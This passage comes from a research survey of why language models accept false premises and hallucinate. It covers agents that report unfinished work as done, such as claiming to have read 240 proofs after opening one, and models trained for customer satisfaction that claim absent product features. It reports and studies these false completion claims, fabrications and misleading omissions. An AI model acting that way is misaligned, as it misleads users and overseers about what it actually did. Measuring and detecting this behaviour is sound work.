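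Larger models have become better at rejecting nonsense. *BullshitBench* gives models 100 prompts built on nonsense, 40 of them about software, and a panel of three other models judges whether each answer rejects it. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Late that year, Anthropic's Claude models began rejecting it more than 70% of the time. In Anthropic's own test, with figures for spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which reproduces charts from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview.

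But an export button doesn't sound odd, as nonsense often does. The closest match to the woman's question may be a set of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of them rest on a false assumption that the asker didn't notice. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) gave five models 500 of these flawed questions and 500 sound ones, and tried to tell the two apart by how confident the models were in their answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the results ranged from 0.49 to 0.58. Asking directly didn't help much either. When asked whether the questions were sound, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.84.

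Some answers are hard to classify as accepting or rejecting the premise. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on requests for reading from a supposed student or professor. Each request included a false statement, such as that sunspots increase every hundred years (the real cycle is about eleven). The models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers. In 29.4% of answers they mixed pushback with praise or agreement, often starting with the agreement. They pushed back less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. A study with 300 people found that readers can take such mixed answers as neutral or even agreement.

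The remaining third or so of the answers aren't all hallucinations. A model that recommends a book on sunspots without correcting the student is unhelpful but may not have said anything false. But a model that explains how to use a nonexistent export button has made up a feature.

Models do far better when the prompt contains the relevant text, evidently because a request influences them much less when they can check it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on questions about documents in the prompt. Across 5,760 questions about facts that the documents never gave, no model invented an answer. The models also rarely agreed with a false premise in a question, and the worst result for any combination of model, format and length was 5 out of 60, or 8.3%.

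None of these results are broken down by whether the false premise was good news, so they don't show whether desirability made models more likely to accept it. A fair test would also include equally plausible but unwelcome premises, such as the one in "How do I stop the app deleting my notes after a year?"

### Written rules and actual practice

Models could learn to describe organisations as they should be even from accurate sources. Organisations publish their rules, promises and plans, but much of what their staff do is never written down. If someone asks how a company or city office works in practice, a model trained on this text might describe the official rules instead.

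The New York audit gives an example from MyCity, the city's online portal, which included the chatbot. The city's website quoted the then mayor, Eric Adams, as promising to "track agency performance in real time" and adding that "we are doing just that". When the auditors asked for details, officials said that MyCity didn't track performance and had never been meant to. A model that had learned only from the website would describe a performance-tracking feature that the city had promised but never built.

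Brick Underground, a New York property site, writes that landlords and brokers "cannot discriminate" over a renter's source of income, then adds that housing voucher holders do experience illegal discrimination. The first statement is a rule, but like "Nobody is smoking in this room", it can sound like a report of what happens. A tenant who wants to know how hard it will be to find a flat needs the second statement more. The chatbot got the law wrong, but an answer that correctly stated only the law would also have misled the tenant.

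This is only a hypothesis. No study seems to have tested directly whether models' answers reflect written rules more than actual practice. The effect may not be large, because models also learn from published audits, news reports and angry reviews. For a well-known organisation, complaints may outnumber official statements.

Testing whether a model follows written rules or is biased toward good news would require organisations whose written rules and actual practice are both well documented, including some whose practice is more generous than their rules. For instance, a shop might have a 30-day limit on returns but routinely accept them after 40 days. A model that answers "30 days" when asked what the shop usually does would be following the written rule, while one biased toward good news should describe the shop as more generous.

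## Agents that report work as done when it was not

An agent is a language model that works through a task by running programs and reading their output. A chatbot that invents an export button usually can't look at the app, but an agent often has the facts in front of it. Suppose the woman asks an agent to copy her 700 notes into another app. It copies 400, stops, and tells her that it has copied all 700. It didn't need to guess, because the text it was working from included every copy command it had issued.

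This is an overclaim, a report of work or success that the agent's own records contradict. Gaps in the training text explain wrong birthdays and invented precedents well, but they can't explain this. The false answer still matches what should be true in all three senses of "should", because a complete copy would be good, the woman asked for one, and people who report on a job have usually finished it.

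### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents OverclaimBench, a set of five long but feasible reading tasks. Each asks for a one-page brief on a folder of files. Agents audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the settings of a cloud system (100), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221), check a collection of mathematical proofs (240) or plan a software team's next few weeks from its backlog (519). The researchers broke no tools and withheld no files, and each folder fits in the context window of every proprietary model tested. The prompts ask agents to explain how they scoped the review.

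Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which leaves 1,140 runs. A file counts as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appears in no other file. This rule is lenient, since a file may have hundreds of lines. If the agent touched every file, a program labels the run "all files touched". Otherwise, a judge model compares the agent's report with the list of untouched files and gives one of three verdicts: *admission* if the report discloses the gap, *omission* if it doesn't, and *overclaim* if it explicitly claims a complete review. The judge made each judgment eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the runs.

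Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. They explicitly claimed to have completed 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, left the gap undisclosed in 27.5% and acknowledged it in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading.

| Model | All files touched | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
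| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
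| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions can be subtler. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the model what is in it. Agents can report accurately, though. In another run, Claude Opus 5 opened 87 of the 240 proofs and told the user that the unread ones were "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

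Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Losing count might explain the claim when an agent has read 215 of 221 files, but it is a poor explanation when the agent has opened only one.

Some agents also hand part of the reading to subagents, which work separately and send back their findings, so the main agent doesn't see the whole record. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 87% to 97%, and explicit overclaims fell from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs. However, among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. This may not mean that delegation makes agents less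 honest, because the remaining gaps were smaller and the main agent may not have known that a subagent skipped a file. The 81% figure from runs without subagents is therefore cleaner evidence about the agents' honesty.

Each folder also contained between one and four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm that someone had switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others, so the false claim itself doesn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. But a user who knows about the gap can have someone check the remaining files.

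These rates come from long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus.

A smaller observation in the paper comes closest to a model mistaking what should be true for what is true. The model read a file containing a faulty proof but described the proof that should have been there. The researchers had given it only that file and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step with the condition that the standard argument needs, not the weaker one in the file. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any.

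Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and didn't check this version. The correct proof is also the usual one, so the example can't show whether the model was following what should be true or what is usual. A proof that avoids a common textbook mistake would distinguish the two, because a model that put the mistake back in would be following what is usual.

### Reports from everyday coding

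Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, searched real sessions between developers and coding agents for claims in the agent's reports that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They classified 339 such claims, a few of them in more than one category. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, 13.3% misreported an observation such as a count or a test result, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3% credited real work or information to the wrong place, such as a different version of the program.

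In the main example, a developer's program kept failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The developer restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after the developer challenged it. The routine handled the database commands in chunks and discarded every chunk that began with a comment. All of them did, so it created no tables.

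The agent did make the edit, but it was mistaken about what the edit did. It described the routine by its purpose, much as a model might assume that a function called "compute_max" returns a maximum. The agent had the code but hadn't worked out what it would do or run it to see. Ignorance can therefore explain this error, but not the claim to have read 240 proofs.

Most of the disputed claims seem to be of this kind. Only 13 of the 339 misreported whether or when the agent had done something, or what a particular action had changed. The sample may undercount these misreports, because a developer soon notices when a repair fails but has little reason to check which files an agent opened. Still, everyday overclaims are mostly unfounded claims about results, and the argument that the agent must have had the facts applies less strongly to them.

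To find out how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues also drew a random sample of 435 work reports and compared each with the session that led up to it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. Unfaithful claims include those that go beyond the evidence as well as those the evidence contradicts.

They then built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra a report and the records from before the report. The model picks out the claims it can check, compares them with the records and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, citing its evidence. The categories from the first part of the study guide the comparison. For example, the detector checks whether a test result belongs to the version of the program named in the report.

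On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector found 87% of those that the researchers had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. One report described a list as having "infinite scroll", but FaithDetector found that it had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector can also be too strict. In one case, an installation that normally creates a certain file had succeeded, but FaithDetector rejected the claim that the file had been created, since nobody had looked for it afterwards. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, so the scores could be somewhat too high. The results still show that the records often contain enough evidence to expose a false report.

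### What the laboratories measure

AI companies now measure overclaiming too. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system card (its account of how it tested the models) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes the same measure. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

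Digital Applied's (2026) guide to the Fable 5 card puts the model's rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed to have done a complete review in 39% of its runs. Fable 5's two rates come from different tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but a low rate on one kind of report evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

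Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic reports in its card for the later Mythos 5.1 that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. The falsehood in those cases comes from the instructions, so the result is evidence of how the model responds to requests, not of a tendency to report good news.

### Do agents also report failure when they succeeded?

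If agents made careless errors in both directions, they would sometimes report that a finished job had failed. Studies that look only for false success would miss these reports. OverclaimBench labels a run as "all files touched" without checking the agent's account, so it would miss an agent that read every file but claimed to have read half. Yang and colleagues' random sample could include false reports of failure, but they don't separate these from false reports of success.

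Better evidence comes from tasks with a checkable outcome. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined agents that handle email, payments and shopping in a simulated set of apps called AppWorld. Each agent ends by writing either "success" or "fail" to a database, and a program checks the result. In the 1,879 failed runs with a status, the agents wrote "success" 1,425 times and "fail" 454 times. Advani's totals for all runs also contain 454 "fail" entries, which implies that no agent reported a success as a failure, though his counts for individual agent designs differ by two, so the true number may not be exactly zero. The models are old and include GPT-4o.

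This asymmetry is strong, but it could arise without a desirability effect. An agent that writes "success" whatever happens can make only favourable errors. Two other agent designs in AppWorld wrote "success" whenever they finished, so Advani excluded them.

Instructions can also suppress reports of failure. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 361 desktop tasks. The agent's prompt reserved the failure option for unrecoverable errors and told it not to question an earlier stage's decision that a task was possible. The agent failed 71 tasks, claimed success on 64 of those and never declared a failure. It succeeded on the other 290 and claimed success on 267. The remaining 23 probably include 20 impossible tasks that the system rightly refused, so there is little sign that the agent underreported success. The earlier stage wrongly approved seven impossible tasks,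 and in four of them the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible but then deferred to the earlier decision.

Agents understate their progress when they have to report it along the way. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents solve simulated customers' phone problems and label the stage of the task in every message. Most of the models were least accurate in the middle of the task. In the five set-ups where this was the weakest stage, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels placed the agent before its first action, and the rest marked the task as complete too early.

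Three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, did well in the middle of tasks but labelled only 48% to 64% of completed tasks as complete. When they mislabelled a completed task, they always named an earlier stage. This apparent underclaiming may be reasonable caution, because the benchmark counts a task as complete once the simulated system is in the right state, while the models often waited until the customer said that the problem was solved.

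Agents can also fail to notice that they have succeeded. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) had 20 models control a simulated household robot using only camera images, with no confirmation that an action had worked. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 39.9% of episodes, but both reached it and reported it correctly in only 17.4%, often because it ran out of steps without reporting anything. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of episodes, and both reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more prone to false reports.

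Agents' errors about their progress lean toward overstating it mainly in final reports, where the user expects to hear that the work is done.

### Plans, checks and appearances

One explanation is that the agent reports its plan as the result. Adding one word turns the planned step "Read all 240 files" into the claim "I read all 240 files." In Searle's terms, the agent copies its shopping list and presents it as a record of what was bought. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that said it had added tooltips (small explanatory labels) in seven places, when in one of them it had only prepared the code to show one.

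But agents respond to signs of failure rather than simply reciting their plans. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that when a tool fails, agents make up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Whether they do so depends almost entirely on whether the tool signals the failure. If it does, they report the failure honestly. This may be why agents make so many false reports on OverclaimBench. An agent that never opens a file gets no error message, so it has to notice that its record doesn't show the file being opened.

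The plan account also predicts that agents will falsely report steps that nobody wanted. Suppose the woman's agent plans to delete the original notes after copying them, and she asks whether it has already done so, hoping it has not. An agent that reports its plan would say yes even if it had not deleted them, while an agent biased toward good news would say no even if it had. None of these studies includes such a case.

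The agent may also treat a passing check as proof of more than it checked. Yang and colleagues put 56 of the 339 claims they studied in a category much like this. One agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, where it started in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

In *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a database while a hidden process put the fault back about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, each time after a test that happened to succeed before the fault returned. Without the hidden process, all 17 agents repaired the database and reported it correctly. Similarly, in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an item to a shop, received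 a forged message that the return had succeeded, and finished without checking the order.

These agents had been careless, but they had evidence for what they reported. Sending them forged failure messages would show whether they trust bad news as readily. An agent that follows its checks would report failure if it received an error after a return that had gone through. Trust in a passing check does little to explain the unread proofs, however, because Claude Sonnet 5 had no check indicating that it had read the other 239.

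Agents may also have learned in training to look successful. That would fit the true but misleading sentence about compiling 221 modules, and such agents might overclaim less when users can check. Advani's results on simulated customer service seem to fit this explanation. False claims of success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, but 3% in telecom tasks, where the customer could check the phone. Advani cautions that telecom was the only setting of its kind and may differ from the others in additional ways.

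Agents can be too optimistic throughout a task, not only in their final reports. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chances of success before, during and after a task, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Overclaiming can also be easy to reduce. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, one extra prompt sentence naming a way to report failure cut dishonest answers by a factor of about ten.

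*EnvOpt* (2026) gives an example of how training could fail to correct this habit. Two agents tried to deliver audio clips before they had permission, and the tool rejected both attempts. One agent apologised and explained the problem, while the other told the user that it had "prepared and delivered the bundle". The automatic check covered only the final state of the system and gave both agents full reward.

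## What in training could cause it

If training fails to penalise false reports, that would explain why a model keeps making them, but not why its errors would tend in one direction. At least four features of training could produce plausible falsehoods. Depending on the feature, the errors would follow what is good, what is usual or what the asker wants to hear.

### Text that describes plans as facts

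Software specifications often use the present tense for code that programmers still have to write. Press releases describe products before they ship. A hospital guideline may state that nurses check every patient's wristband, when its writers know only that nurses should.

In pretraining, a model gets the same credit for predicting a plan as for predicting a report, so it may learn that apps generally have the features their makers describe. Kalai and colleagues describe a related problem, "Garbage in, Garbage out", in which base models repeat errors from their training text. A specification isn't an error, though, and misleads the model only if the model takes it for a report.

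A base model could make this mistake even if it had learned its training text perfectly. Suppose 70% of the texts about small note-taking apps describe an export feature, but only 50% of the apps have one that works, because some makers dropped the feature and never corrected the announcement. A model that fits the text will give an unfamiliar app a 70% chance of having the feature, which is 20 percentage points too high.

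The effect may not be large, because a model has to distinguish plans from reports to predict the text that follows them. A specification goes on to cover deadlines and open questions, while a manual goes on to cover troubleshooting. Many documents also carry labels such as "draft" or "coming soon". The difficulty comes after training, when a user asks how to export her notes and the question doesn't indicate whether the answer should resemble a manual or a plan.

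If the training text causes these errors, they would already appear in base models. Sivaprasad and colleagues found a drift toward the ideal in base Llama models, although long-tailed quantities may explain part of it. The direction of the errors would also depend on who writes about a subject. Models would describe products as better than they are when only the makers write about them, and would describe things people mostly write about to complain, such as airline customer service, as worse than they are. A general pull toward the good would not explain errors that make things look worse.

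This is still a conjecture. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a small model on descriptions of invented products, including abandoned plans for only one copy, and then asking both which features the products have. If half of the abandoned plans were for unwelcome features, such as a new fee, the experiment would also show whether the model repeats all plans or favours the welcome ones.

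### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make certain errors even if every sentence it learns from is true. Their proof connects writing statements to the easier task of classifying them as true or false. Any model that can write text can be used for this task, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the model often misclassifies statements of some kind, it must also write false ones.

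To make this precise, they imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and the other half are random plausible errors. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid answers to a question, |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which pretraining tends to keep small. For a birthday, |V| is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and |E| is 364, so |V|/|E| is only about half a percentage point. A model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore get at least about 19% of them wrong when it writes them, if δ is small.

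Post-training could then teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for none. If a guess has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

while "I don't know" always scores 0. A guess at a birthday has only a 1 in 365 chance, but that still beats nothing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the version that guesses.

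A different scoring rule would remove the incentive. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. Suppose a model is 80% sure that the note-taking app has an export button. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, which seems to be a slip), and answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. Answering is then worth −1, so the model does better by admitting that it doesn't know.

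This arithmetic shows what the tests reward, but not how strongly they have shaped any particular model. An OpenAI chart for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, is one piece of evidence that post-training matters. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

### How often leading models guess

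Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's hallucination rate as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so it covers only the questions that the model didn't get fully right. A model that always admits when it doesn't know would score 0%. In the table, the rates for the two GPT-6.2 models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

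| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A model can have a high rate and still answer most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. Some of those wrong answers may not be guesses, since a model can also repeat an error that was common in its training text.

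The large AI companies compete on many of the same public benchmarks, so the benchmarks alone can't easily explain why rates range from 4% to 59%. The companies' own training choices presumably matter too. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be what makes models guess, because LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%.

Scoring may also reward restraint. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains on the company's overall index partly to fewer hallucinations. The latest version of the index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

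### Why guesses can all err the same way

A reward for guessing explains why a model answers at all, but not which answer it gives. In Kalai and colleagues' analysis of rare facts, the right answer is random, so no wrong answer is more likely than another. But the features of apps follow patterns, which make some wrong answers more likely than others.

Suppose 80% of note-taking apps can export notes, and a model knows nothing else about the app in question. If it answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, as a well-calibrated base model might, it will wrongly say "yes" about 16% of apps and wrongly say "no" about another 16%. Training that scores answers only as right or wrong rewards the model for always giving the likelier answer, which is "yes". It will then be wrong about only 20% of apps, but every error will be a claim that an app can export notes when it can't.

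These errors would look like a desirability effect to anyone who collected them, but they come entirely from how common export features are. If 80% of apps deleted old notes after a year, the same training would produce only unwelcome errors, because the model would wrongly tell users of the other 20% that their old notes were going to be deleted.

### Training for satisfied customers

People who can't check an answer may prefer good news, and RLHF would then reward a model for giving it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Machine Bullshit* with a simulated shop. A customer choosing between three products sees only their prices and asks an AI assistant, which has a list of their features, for a particular feature. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, with the feature listed as present, listed as absent or not mentioned for the cheapest product,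 for a total of 3,600 cases.

They gave these cases to two small models, before and after a round of RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Another model then judged whether each reply claimed that the feature was present, claimed that it was absent or left the matter open. The replies claimed that it was present this often:

| What the list said about the feature | Llama-3-8b, before | Llama-3-8b, after | Llama-2-7b, before | Llama-2-7b, after |
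| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The training succeeded by its own standard, since more than 80% of replies now got the top satisfaction rating. But afterward, both models usually told customers that the product had the feature even when the list they were given showed that it did not.

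When the list didn't mention the feature, we can compare how often the models made up good news and bad news, which the studies of invented packages and precedents don't allow. Before the training, Llama-3-8b claimed without any basis in 20.9% of these cases that the feature was present and in 16.8% that it was absent, so made-up good news was only slightly more common. Afterwards the figures were 84.5% and 5.8%, or about 15 to 1. For Llama-2-7b, baseless claims that the feature was present rose from 22.3% to 79.1%, while baseless claims that it was absent fell from 16.0% to 10.0%.

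This is strong evidence that training can make a model err more in one direction than another. But it doesn't show whether the model favors the desirable answer or the one the user wants to hear, because every customer wanted the feature. None of them was like the journalist with the hostile review, who would have been pleased to hear that the feature was missing.

Some of the misleading replies contain no clear falsehood. In one scenario, a customer insists on a television with an OLED display. The assistant has a list of three sets, one with an LED panel and two with no screen type given. Before the training, Llama-2-7b reported this to the customer. Afterwards it said that the two unspecified sets could offer "superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which is why people buy OLED screens, but it never said that either set had one.

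Liang and colleagues also studied true statements that leave out something crucial, which they call paltering. They estimated that paltering in a reply worsened customers' choices nearly twice as much after the training as before, while the harm from each unsupported claim stayed about the same. An agent misleads in much the same way when it truthfully reports that it compiled a set of files but doesn't mention that it never opened many of them.

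### Indifference or confusion

The training could have made the models worse at reading the list, or changed only what they told the customer. To find out, Liang and colleagues asked the models a multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability they gave to the answer as their belief. They compared these beliefs with what the models claimed. After the training, the models made claims much more often, especially when their measured belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had mainly stopped basing their claims on the facts, rather than become confused about them.

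They express this as a Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

p is the model's belief that a statement is true, from 0 to 1, y is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and r is the correlation between the two. If the model asserts what it believes and denies what it disbelieves, the index is close to 0. If its claims are unrelated to its beliefs, the index is 1. A model that consistently lies also scores close to 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs, so the sign of r is needed to distinguish it from an honest model. The training raised the index by 0.285.

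The index measures indifference but not optimism. A model that chose its claims by tossing a coin would score 1, even though it would make positive and negative claims equally often. The shares of positive and negative claims are needed to show which way the errors lean.

Liang and colleagues also report values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, neither of which had this special training. These numbers are hard to trust because the correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, would give 0.52 and 0.87 by the formula. The test also used only scenarios in which the product had a stated flaw. If the truth hardly varies from case to case, a model's beliefs may hardly vary either, leaving little for its claims to correlate with.

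The shopping experiment also does not show that commercial chatbots have become this unreliable. Its models were small even by the standards of 2025, and their extra training aimed specifically at immediate satisfaction, whereas companies usually also train for accuracy and other goals. The models already replied like assistants before this training, so the experiment compares two kinds of assistant, not an assistant with a base model.

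The effect was also much weaker in other settings. Llama-3-8b's unsupported claims rose by 55.6% in the shopping scenarios, but by 9.4% across a wider range of assistant roles and by 4.2% on political questions. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF and similar methods reduced some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions. The effect of such training evidently depends on what the raters reward and whether they can check it.

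### Training toward approved behaviour

Raters may also reward answers for being fair, polite and reasonable. A model trained on their ratings might come to expect people to behave this way too, and so describe how people should behave when asked how they do behave. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) looks for such a bias by testing how well models predict human choices.

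The study compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained version from the same organisation. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In one game, a seller who knows whether a product is good sends the buyer a message about it, and the buyer decides whether to buy. This happens 20 times, and the seller profits from every sale, so the buyer has to work out how far to trust the messages. In the other games, people divided a sum of money, haggled over a price, or played repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes.

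At each decision, the researchers took the probability each model gave to each option, such as "accept" or "reject". The model whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices won the comparison. They left out cases where neither model predicted well or either one rarely gave a usable answer. For contrast, they ran the same kind of comparison on one-round games and on choices between two lotteries.

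| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models' lead over the post-trained models at predicting people in multi-round games doesn't depend on the prompt's format, because the base models still did better by about 5 to 1 when both received identical text. The lead was also larger among the bigger models. Post-training can't simply have damaged the general ability to predict people, since the post-trained models did better in one-shot games, in lotteries and in the opening rounds.

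Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "normative bias". Raters approve of cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, so post-trained models predict the behaviour that people endorse. Those predictions are accurate when people follow the norms, but less accurate in longer games, where people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges.

### Good or merely rational

Shapira and colleagues describe the "normative" bias as one toward fairness and cooperation, but they measure closeness to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In the one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.62 with it.

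An equilibrium needn't be fair or kind. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for each player to betray the other, though both would be better off cooperating. A model that leans too far toward that equilibrium predicts that people will be more selfish than they are. The measurement therefore shows a shift toward what is rational, or the textbook solution. Shapira and colleagues point out that one-shot games are common in the training text and that post-training may reinforce textbook answers. In the terms used for the export button, that would make the predictions more regular but not necessarily more desirable.

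The base models' 213 wins to 22 show that they are better at telling which situations lead people to accept, buy or cooperate. The result also leaves open whether post-trained models expect people to be too nice, because a correlation with people's choices doesn't change when every prediction is off by the same amount. A model could overestimate the chance of cooperation by 20 percentage points in every round and still win. One could test for this by comparing the average rate of cooperation that post-trained models predict with the real rate.

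One of the extra tests hints that niceness isn't the main problem. Shapira and colleagues repeated the bargaining and price-haggling comparisons with prompts that gave the model various roles. With a selfish role, base models beat post-trained models by 100 comparisons to 6, almost the same as the 101 to 5 with the standard prompt. If post-trained models had done badly mainly because they expected too much fairness, the selfish role should have helped them.

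The base models' success is also evidence against a strong version of the idea that models learn ideals from their training text. If the text had taught them mainly how people ought to behave, they should have been poor at predicting players who bluff and retaliate. The prompt did include the earlier rounds of each game, but the models must still have learned a good deal about how people respond to the way other players treat them.

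### How a reward can favour what is both common and good

Shapira and colleagues also cite a formula for what RLHF produces when it works ideally. It multiplies the base model's probability for each answer x by a factor that grows with the reward r(x):

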